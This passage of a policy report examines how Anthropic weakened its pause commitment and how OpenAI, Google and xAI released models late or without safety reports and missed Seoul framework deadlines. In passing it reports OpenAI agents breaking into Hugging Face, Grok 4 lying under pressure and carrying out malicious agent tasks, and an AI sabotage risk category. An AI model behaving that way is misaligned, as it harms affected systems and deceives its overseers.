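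### Anthropic moves competitors into the main rule

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without relying on the footnote. Version 2.2 of its policy still included a promise to pause training until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, has no such unconditional rule.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include a promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security, roughly enough to stop state-backed thieves, is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

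An appendix sets out when competitors' conduct creates a duty. The first two rows below apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. The last row follows from the appendix but isn't in it.

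| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match Anthropic's highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
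| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else, such as a close race with one careless competitor | No duty to delay |

In the last row, three companies are close together in AI development and one of them is careless. Neither duty to delay applies, and Anthropic may go ahead even if it considers the overall risk high. A model that could help a team of experts design a new biological weapon wouldn't trigger those duties either, unless it also met the test for research.

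Uncertainty now also favours going ahead, whereas under the old policy it favoured caution. The appendix requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic admits it will often lack this information. If it had four competitors and were 90% sure that each could make a strong safety argument, it would be only 66% sure that all four could, assuming the judgements were independent. That is hardly strong evidence, so the duty to delay might never arise even if every company were careful.

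Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In theory, a company could reach the same result under both versions, but the old one required it to act and explain itself before relaxing its safeguards.

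### What Anthropic added and removed

Version 3.0 makes a decision to go ahead more visible than the footnote did. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk. The company must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors. If that small contribution is a major factor in the decision, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This gives the trust a veto that it lacks over changes to the policy itself.

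Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals and will be used to grade the company's own progress. One goal is to develop security against the world's best-resourced attackers through unconventional research projects. The goals are not "hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them.

A Risk Report requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether that has happened. The company says that it wants to make outside review normal practice sooner, but that no well-established organisations do this work.

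Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy drops the threshold for AI that can replace an entry-level researcher, along with the written case on misaligned goals that it required. It keeps the much higher threshold for AI that can dramatically accelerate AI development, and adds a category for sabotage by AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. The policy no longer covers nuclear or radiological weapons, and it no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously listed for continuing assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the new policy.

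### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Unlike the argument about small additions to risk, this one would apply even if no rival had yet released anything dangerous, because it concerns who leads the industry later.

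Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It withdrew the promise because of what competitors might do, and did not claim that any of them had met the conditions in footnote 17. No company has cited competition as openly for any other safety framework change described so far.

In its announcement, Anthropic named three further difficulties, the first being unclear evidence of risk. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its models reached a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such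 studies finish.

Anthropic also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later models. It cited the research institute RAND, which says that its highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

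Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. Williams and Freund explain that admitting a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. This defect would exist even without competitors. But it is at least as strong a reason to let someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold as it is to remove the consequences.

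Whether a lone pause would do more harm than good depends largely on how others would react. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a disaster is 1% if Anthropic leads and 3% if a careless rival does, and Anthropic has a 60% chance of leading if it continues. The risk from continuing is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. If Anthropic pauses, the rival leads and the risk is 3%, unless the pause prompts regulation that lowers it to, say, 0.5%. Pausing is safer if the chance of prompting such regulation is above 48%.

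Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger that could have prompted collective action. They doubt that publishing a worrying Risk Report while deploying the model would have the same effect, though nobody has tried either approach. Anthropic has grounds for thinking a pause is less likely to succeed than they suggest. It would be asking governments to act on ambiguous evidence in a climate hostile to regulation, and it might only look alarmist while its rivals took its customers.

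But even if the chance is usually below 48%, that shows only that an unconditional promise to pause would sometimes be a mistake, not that Anthropic needed to limit its duty to two situations that are both hard to prove.

### Was the old promise ever firm?

Some people complained that Anthropic had made its pause commitment look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund partly agree, since many readers thought it was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them. They were less troubled than others when Anthropic removed the commitment, because they already doubted that the company would pause and because a footnote had always made the commitment conditional. Karnofsky calls the old commitments "implied", but others dispute this.

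The text of version 2.2 supports the critics on ASL-3, because Anthropic said explicitly that in the circumstances described "we will pause training". The footnote made an exception for a reckless rival, but Anthropic didn't suggest anywhere in the policy that the prospect of such a rival would be enough. The word "implied" is fairer for higher levels, because Anthropic had hardly defined the safeguards necessary to avoid a pause.

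Anthropic published the change with detailed reasons, as it had promised in Seoul. However, the new policy may no longer fit the Seoul pledge to hold a model back in extreme cases. Signatories are allowed to revise their approach as the science develops, but most of Anthropic's reasons for this change concern rivals and politics.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They compare it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would put less careful companies ahead, or kept the promise and later used the footnote to escape it. They prefer an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value the new reports, especially on models Anthropic uses only internally. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

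They still object that Anthropic grades most of its own work and could have promised more without depending on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They argue that if regulation is the only real solution, Anthropic should push harder for it. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments but not the Risk Reports.

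That last concern may turn out to be the most important. A company that removes its own promise to pause makes it harder for competitors to believe that it would match their restraint. Anthropic's offer to match careful rivals is meant to counter this, but rivals can rely on the offer only if they expect Anthropic to find their safety arguments convincing.

### The April clarification

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the appendix doesn't prevent the company from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The change log uses the weaker phrase "may consider". Neither wording creates a duty, and nothing in version 3.0 had stopped Anthropic from pausing voluntarily. Williams and Freund had noted that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining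 unilateral commitments, and the new sentences don't settle that.

The other main change in version 3.1 affects when the duties to delay can begin. A model now counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The second test requires only that automation is plausibly substantially responsible for the faster progress. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, twice that rate of progress is about 81-fold a year.

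This makes the threshold clearer, and the low standard of proof for what caused a speedup is a useful precaution. But Anthropic still has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic called the changes "mostly clarificatory". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

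## Which models were released without a safety report, and did that break a promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their revised frameworks, so outsiders could compare them with the old versions. A company can also fall short of a promise without revising it, by launching a model before publishing its safety report. The table lists four launches where this happened and one for which the company planned no report.

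| Model | Public release | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with results on severe risks added on 28 April | 22 days, or 34 for the added results |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No report |
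| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

The report dates for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 come from the companies, and TIME counted the 22 days for deep research. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because xAI marked its report "last updated" on 20 August, but TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI still hadn't released one. Either TIME missed the report or xAI posted it later than its date suggests.

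Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reports, so on a lenient reading, a company clearly breaks them only if it never reports or if its report leaves out something it promised to include. But most people who heard the pledge in 2023 probably assumed that the report would come with the model, since that's when users and governments need it. A company that planned to publish later could have specified a deadline, such as two months after release.

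A later deadline is defensible. If staff have to finish the report by launch day, they may rush the tests or neglect more important safety work. A fixed limit of, say, a month after launch might produce better reports, but no company in the table had announced one in advance.

### OpenAI's two late reports

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 as its most advanced multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, according to Neowin's *Inside GPT-4o*. OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which included the model's risk scores, on 8 August. For about twelve weeks, the public had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4o had scored medium or lower, as the beta framework required for release.

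OpenAI writes in the GPT-4o system card that it thoroughly evaluates new models before deploying them, which suggests that it had the main results in May. But Stein-Perlman (2024), in *GPT-4o System Card*, pointed out that METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, contributed tests made after deployment. He greeted the card with "At last" and praised OpenAI for publishing it. Waiting for the outside tests made the report fuller, but OpenAI could have published its own scores in May and added the rest in August.

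Neglect explains why the report was still missing in July better than haste does, because nobody could make OpenAI finish it once the model was out. Haste would explain why the report was missing on launch day, but it would explain the longer delay well only if OpenAI had launched the model with much of the testing undone.

The first users of OpenAI's deep research had the product for three weeks without a system card. OpenAI had promised the card only before wider access, and the delay came mainly from its decision not to count the first group's access as a full release. It also told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch. This delay is easier to defend than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI announced the order of events and the gap was short.

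### Google's "experimental" release

Google used a similar argument a month later for a much larger group of users. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without a safety report. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and had entered LMArena, a public ranking of AI models, in first place.

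On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report still hadn't appeared a week later, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken three sets of promises: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a voluntary G7 code of conduct that it had agreed to follow in October 2023. The G7 code too calls for public reporting on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems.

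Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, she said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them. She said the company would publish the model card at the production launch, with the results of safety tests it had already run.

This policy would be sensible for a small trial, because a company may find faults in the first few weeks and replace the model, and a report on the discarded version would be of little use. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

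The first card also seems to describe the same model that Google had released for feedback. Google ran the card's benchmarks on the version of 25 March, and a footnote in a later edition explained that the model it had called "Preview" was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". When Google published the card on 16 April, people had already been using that model for three weeks.

The pledges contain no exception for experimental releases either. The White House text covers "public releases", and a model that anyone can use for free seems clearly to qualify. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also in scope on both readings of "current industry frontier", since Google claimed that it outperformed its competitors.

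### What the first card left out

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as published on 16 April, had a cover and seven pages, most of which described the model, its training and its benchmark scores. Google reported five automated scores for ordinary content safety and tone, each as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among its completed evaluations and mentioned human red-teaming, but gave no results from either.

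Google didn't discuss bias in the card either. If it meant the card to fulfil the White House pledge, it fell well short.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". He offered two possible explanations, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or even by the time it published the card. Or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all Google users. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

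Bankston's second explanation resembles Doshi's, but Google didn't follow such a policy for long. On 28 April, while still calling the model a preview, Google added a much longer account of its tests for severe risks.

The first explanation is harder to dismiss. In the April card, Google wrote that a range of evaluations had taken place "prior to release". The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has nearly the same sentence without those three words. An editor may have cut them just to shorten the text, but Google also explained in the May edition that its confidence in the new model's safety had come from testing the previous one, Gemini 2.0.

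Google's framework allows for this. It sets critical capability levels, its version of capability thresholds, and places an alert threshold well below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The method resembles Anthropic's old sixfold margin and depends on progress being fairly smooth. Based on Gemini 2.0, Google was confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level, and it didn't reach one in Google's later tests.

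It did, however, reach an alert threshold in Google's tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that its models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future" and responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In one set of autonomous hacking challenges, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. In biology, Google found that the model gave detailed and accurate technical answers but didn't consistently get users past the main obstacles to making a weapon.

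These results support Google's view that the release was safe by its own standard. They also include a warning that AI models may soon be of serious help to hackers. That warning is useful to the people who defend computer systems, but they had to wait more than a month for it while anyone could use the model.

The delay did improve the quality of the figures somewhat. In May, Google recalculated the March model's ordinary safety scores with better tests. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reduction in unsafe answers to text prompts rose from 3.6 percentage points to 7.0. For image prompts, the reduction shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and the gain in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google cautions that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a launch-day report would have contained numbers that Google soon replaced, which is one argument for treating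 such reports as first drafts that a company updates in public.

Google also said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding, which can behave quite differently from the original. For the updated model it released in May, Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and relied on the March model's results for the other severe risks. In April it had promised to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", but the May edition omits that sentence.

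The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), seems to have come out in late June, three months after the launch. Kahn and Nolan note that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card, which came out the same month, and drew similar criticism. The date of a report therefore isn't a sufficient test, since a report can be published on time and still lack detail.

### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

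The campaign group PauseAI made the most detailed case against Google in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The group relies on two of the commitments' eight paragraphs, arguing that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly broke paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders.

Paragraph I also asks companies to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI points out that the first report came "almost a month" after release (22 days) and didn't mention outside testing. The delay matters here mainly because it raises doubts about how much testing Google had done before launch. If the tests were finished, Google should have been able to publish at least a summary quickly. But Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and "as appropriate" let it decide whether it needed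 outside evaluations. PauseAI is therefore right to speak only of the spirit of this paragraph.

Paragraph VIII, which requires an explanation of "how, if at all," outsiders take part, is harder for Google.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|
| 2–9 April | Didn't answer Fortune's questions about the British and American government institutes |
| 16 April | Didn't mention outside testers in the first model card |
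| 28 April | Mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them |
| 29 August | Named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME, and said the UK AI Security Institute received the model after its release |

The UK AI Security Institute is the government body that tests frontier models. Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, so the question was reasonable. Google answered it 157 days after the launch, though one sentence admitting the late access would have been enough.

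The charge under paragraph VIII seems to me the soundest of those made against Google, at least from April to August. Google's defenders could fairly point out that the paragraph is worded to cover a company's general process, so it doesn't require a list of testers for each model, and that it sets no date, like the reporting pledge. But Google's first card didn't explain that process, and the only evaluators it described as separate from the development team were Google staff, and a promise to explain means little when a company stays silent after journalists ask directly.

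The UK institute also got access late. An institute that receives a model only after launch can still find dangers, but it can't influence the decision to release. The Seoul text didn't oblige Google to go to the British government first, however. It mentions a company's home government, which for Google is the American one, and leaves even that to the company's judgment. Google did create a misleading impression when it told TIME that its models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". A reader would naturally take this to mean checks before release.

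### The letter from 60 lawmakers

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter signed by sixty members of the UK parliament from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories called the late report a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google's statement that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, was a reply to this letter.

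The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would have ended the argument about "experimental" releases. They also asked for a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations, and for the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. Each request fills a gap in the Seoul text, so the signatories implicitly conceded that the text was too loose to settle whether Google had broken its promise.

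Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised OpenAI's framework, was unconvinced by the letter. He pointed out that neither the pledge to report publicly nor the White House pledge specifies when to report. He also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. He considered Meta and xAI far worse than Google at publishing test results. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because Google DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London.

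His point about internal use is stronger now, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on an unreleased model. No one could have learned about them from a launch-day report. But launch reports are still useful for dangers that come from public access, such as a novice getting a model's help with a biological weapon. Google's promises were also about releases, so the importance of internal use doesn't excuse it from keeping them.

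Stein-Perlman later accepted that, on balance, Google hadn't fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, after others pointed him to PauseAI's full argument and the UK institute's late access. He added that he perhaps didn't care much about those particular commitments.

Haste explains this case best. Google wanted as many people as possible to have the model "asap", though delaying the launch by three weeks would have given it time to produce a short card. The label "experimental" gave it a reason to launch without the card. But haste doesn't explain the five months of silence about the UK institute. The answer was embarrassing, and giving it would have taken no time.

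### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The next day, when it announced its new framework, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".

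The two statements are consistent only because OpenAI decides which of its models are frontier models. Readers can test that decision using the comparison tables in Google's April and May model cards, which give these scores for four OpenAI models, most of them reported by OpenAI itself.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6.4% | 5.4% | 14.0%, text questions only | 20.3% |
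| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.4% | 66.3% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 44.9% | 52.9% | 60.4% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.0% | 54.6% | 49.3% | 69.1% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 62.5% | 41.6% | 13.8% | 49.4% |

OpenAI was right that o3 is stronger than GPT-4.1, since it beats GPT-4.1 on all five tests. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so when GPT-4.1 launched, the public couldn't yet use the model that supposedly put it behind the frontier.

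OpenAI also hadn't applied this standard to GPT-4.5. Its older model o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on four of the five tests, yet OpenAI published safety findings for GPT-4.5 and named it in the April announcement as an example of its practice. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4.5 on both coding tests and worse on the other three, so it isn't obvious why GPT-4.5 would count as a frontier release and GPT-4.1 wouldn't.

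OpenAI still has a good case that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model under the Seoul definition, because it didn't match Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond and 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI probably broke the White House pledge, because GPT-4.1 was much more capable than the models of July 2023. Someone who thinks the pledge's standard for a frontier model rises over time could reasonably disagree.

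OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, though it did publish one for o3 and o4-mini when it launched them. If those more capable models were below the danger thresholds, GPT-4.1 probably was too. But you can't tell much from a model's capability about how well it refuses harmful requests or withstands jailbreaks, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can do more damage than a stronger one with good safeguards. GPT-4o's safety report couldn't fill the gap either, because OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as the more capable model.

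The wording of OpenAI's 15 April promise also left it free to publish late again. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to publish findings with each release "just as we've done" for a list of earlier products, which includes GPT-4o and deep research. But it had published its findings on GPT-4o about twelve weeks after release, and those on deep research 22 days after.

OpenAI's own definition is clearly the best explanation for GPT-4.1's missing report. The company openly said there would be no report and explained why, which doesn't look like neglect. OpenAI released three models that week, so haste may have made the narrow definition attractive, but the company still prepared a report for the other two.

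### Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. During the hour-long demonstration, Elon Musk called the model "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). He and his team didn't mention that a day earlier the Grok chatbot had spouted antisemitic ideas and called itself "MechaHitler". They published no safety report.

xAI had signed only one of the two sets of pledges, the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests. xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed or would be published.

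Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether the results warranted more safeguards.

Releasing models without a safety report did break a promise. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the model's biology skills as the company's area of highest concern. On a test of practical virology problems, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the web version scored 44% and the developer version 47%, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI removed its safeguards for these tests, as it should when measuring what a model can do.

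xAI said that because of these abilities it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. With its protections on, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's own test set, even when testers added jailbreaks. xAI concluded that the overall risk of misuse was low. Other results were less comforting. Grok 4 made statements that contradicted its own beliefs in 43% of the questions in a test that puts models under pressure to lie, and it carried out 14% of the malicious tasks in a test of AI agents.

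The card doesn't resolve Marks's concern about the launch. In August, xAI reported on the products "now available" and described the instructions and filters in place "as of this writing", but it didn't say when it had switched on the filters. Outsiders therefore can't tell, as they could have from a report on launch day, whether a model that scored better than human virologists was on sale for some weeks without the filters.

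xAI also repeated Google's omission. It cited third-party testing to show that Grok 4 was less capable of hacking than a human professional, but it didn't name the tester or say whether any government was involved. Paragraph VIII asks for exactly that kind of explanation.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for safety reports, so xAI's delay of about six weeks is no clearer a breach than Google's delay of three. The earlier Grok models are a stronger case against xAI, because by July 2025 it had moved on to their successor without reporting on them. The lack of a deadline stops being an excuse once the company has replaced the model.

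Neglect seems the best explanation for xAI launching Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI offered no definition that would exempt the model and called it state of the art in its model card. The company had apparently done some tests, was also late with its safety framework, and had skipped reports before. Haste probably contributed, but a company that was only in a hurry would have found it easier to tell a journalist that a report was coming.

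### Did this continue in 2026?

xAI went from missing safety reports to publishing them regularly. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November 2025, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026. Both use the same refusal test as Grok 4, so outsiders can compare that result across the models. Cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 followed later in 2026. xAI had at least stopped releasing its main models without any report, though this doesn't establish that each card was out on launch day.

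xAI has changed how it describes the purpose of a model card. In August 2025 it organised the Grok 4 card around abuse, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. In the Grok 4.5 card, it wrote that the "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations, so that people know where it is most useful. Those details cover part of what xAI affirmed in Seoul, but a card written mainly to help customers choose a model may not explain much about how the company assesses risks.

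## Which deadlines and resource pledges were missed?

The Seoul signatories set no deadline for safety reports, but each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Outsiders can also check two other plans from the period against a number or a date. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to research on controlling future AI, and Anthropic set up an independent trust that would eventually choose most of its directors.

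### The Paris deadline

METR's list from early 2025 and the later editions of METR's survey show what each of the twenty signatories had done.

| Record | Original sixteen | Joined on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework on the early 2025 list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Draft on that list, final version by December | xAI | |
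| Framework by March 2025 | | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the original sixteen had a finished framework at about the time of the summit. Amazon seems to have finished its own just before the summit, since the file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests it was last changed on 9 February. IBM summarised the governance it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both companies separately.

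METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. A company that needed only a few more weeks would have published by then. Nvidia is the only signatory whose delay seems to be simply due to a lack of time, since it signed three days before the summit and had a framework by March.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It took 10 February as the deadline and found that ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise by then. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

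The number of original signatories without a framework on METR's list is also six, though The Midas Project's announcement doesn't name the companies that got an F. If METR's six are all among the ten that fell short, the other four, including Meta and xAI, had published something that The Midas Project considered incomplete.

The Midas Project's grades are its own opinion of how good each policy is on paper and, where there is evidence, in practice. They are a poor guide to who met the deadline, because a company could publish on time and still get a low grade for vague thresholds, a fault the group found in every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. METR's list is the better record of who published, but METR says listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it.

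Some of the documents published on time also commit companies to less than they seem to. Meta, for example, limits its protection against theft to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it can weigh security against profit. The summit governments published no comparable assessment. ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites the Midas tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

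### Were the companies that missed it racing hardest?

Competitive pressure doesn't seem to explain the missing frameworks, because the companies closest to the lead missed the deadline less often than the others. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were competing most openly to build the strongest model in early 2025. Four of these five had a finished framework, and xAI had a draft. Of the other eleven original signatories, five had a framework and six didn't.

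This division is rough. Amazon and Microsoft arguably belong with the leaders because they had invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Both published, so moving them would strengthen the pattern: six of the seven leaders would have published, compared with three of the other nine.

Neglect explains the missed framework deadlines better than competition does. Writing a framework takes some staff time but doesn't delay a model until the model nears a threshold, so a company gains little on its rivals by skipping it. Companies behind the frontier may also have decided that a promise about frontier models no longer applied to them. That is a weak excuse, because they had signed it, and Cohere, G42 and Naver published frameworks though they weren't leaders either.

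The leaders' good record is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could meet the deadline without writing anything new. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and METR was already comparing theirs with Google DeepMind's in August 2024. A company under competitive pressure can also publish on time but word its framework to keep its freedom, as Google DeepMind did when it made its adoption of the protocols depend on other companies.

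Politics may explain some of the missing frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) had published one by December 2025. Chinese companies had made similar promises at home, and these three may have seen little reason to write another document for foreign governments. But this doesn't explain why Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute hadn't published either. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the summit, and G42, which is from the United Arab Emirates like the Institute, did publish a framework.

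### xAI sets its own date and misses it

xAI is the exception, because it was racing hard and was also late. Around the time of the Paris summit it released a draft, and the copy that METR links to has 20 February 2025 in its file name. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". It also didn't explain how xAI would choose and introduce safeguards.

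The draft therefore placed no limits on the Grok models already in use or on any that xAI was training at the time. With all existing models exempt, it fulfilled almost none of what the signatories had promised, although publishing it may have looked like meeting the deadline.

xAI set 10 May as the date for a final version, three months after the summit opened, and The Midas Project noticed when the day passed without one. Few of the misses in 2025 are as clear as this. A company can complain that a government's deadline was unrealistic or its wording ambiguous, but xAI had picked this date itself, after it had already written a draft. Two months later it launched Grok 4, without a safety report.

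By December 2025, xAI had finished its Risk Management Framework, and METR's two surveys allow a rough comparison with the draft.

| Element, as METR classified it | Draft (March survey) | Final version (December survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | Yes |
| Accountability arrangements | No | Yes |
| When or how often to test | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | No | No |
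| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | No | No |

xAI's final version was better overall, and the most important improvement is its condition for halting deployment. It did worse on testing, which is odd, but METR may have read a similar passage more strictly the second time, so xAI may not have dropped a promise.

On 30 December 2025, xAI replaced this document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025). The company states that the new policy complies with California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect two days later. xAI had missed both the Paris deadline and its own, but it had a policy ready when the law required one, as one would expect if it had been neglecting a duty that nobody enforced. However, the legal deadline was also easier to meet, because by then xAI only had to adapt a finished text.

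xAI's new framework contains two numerical limits. The company will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test that pressures models to lie.

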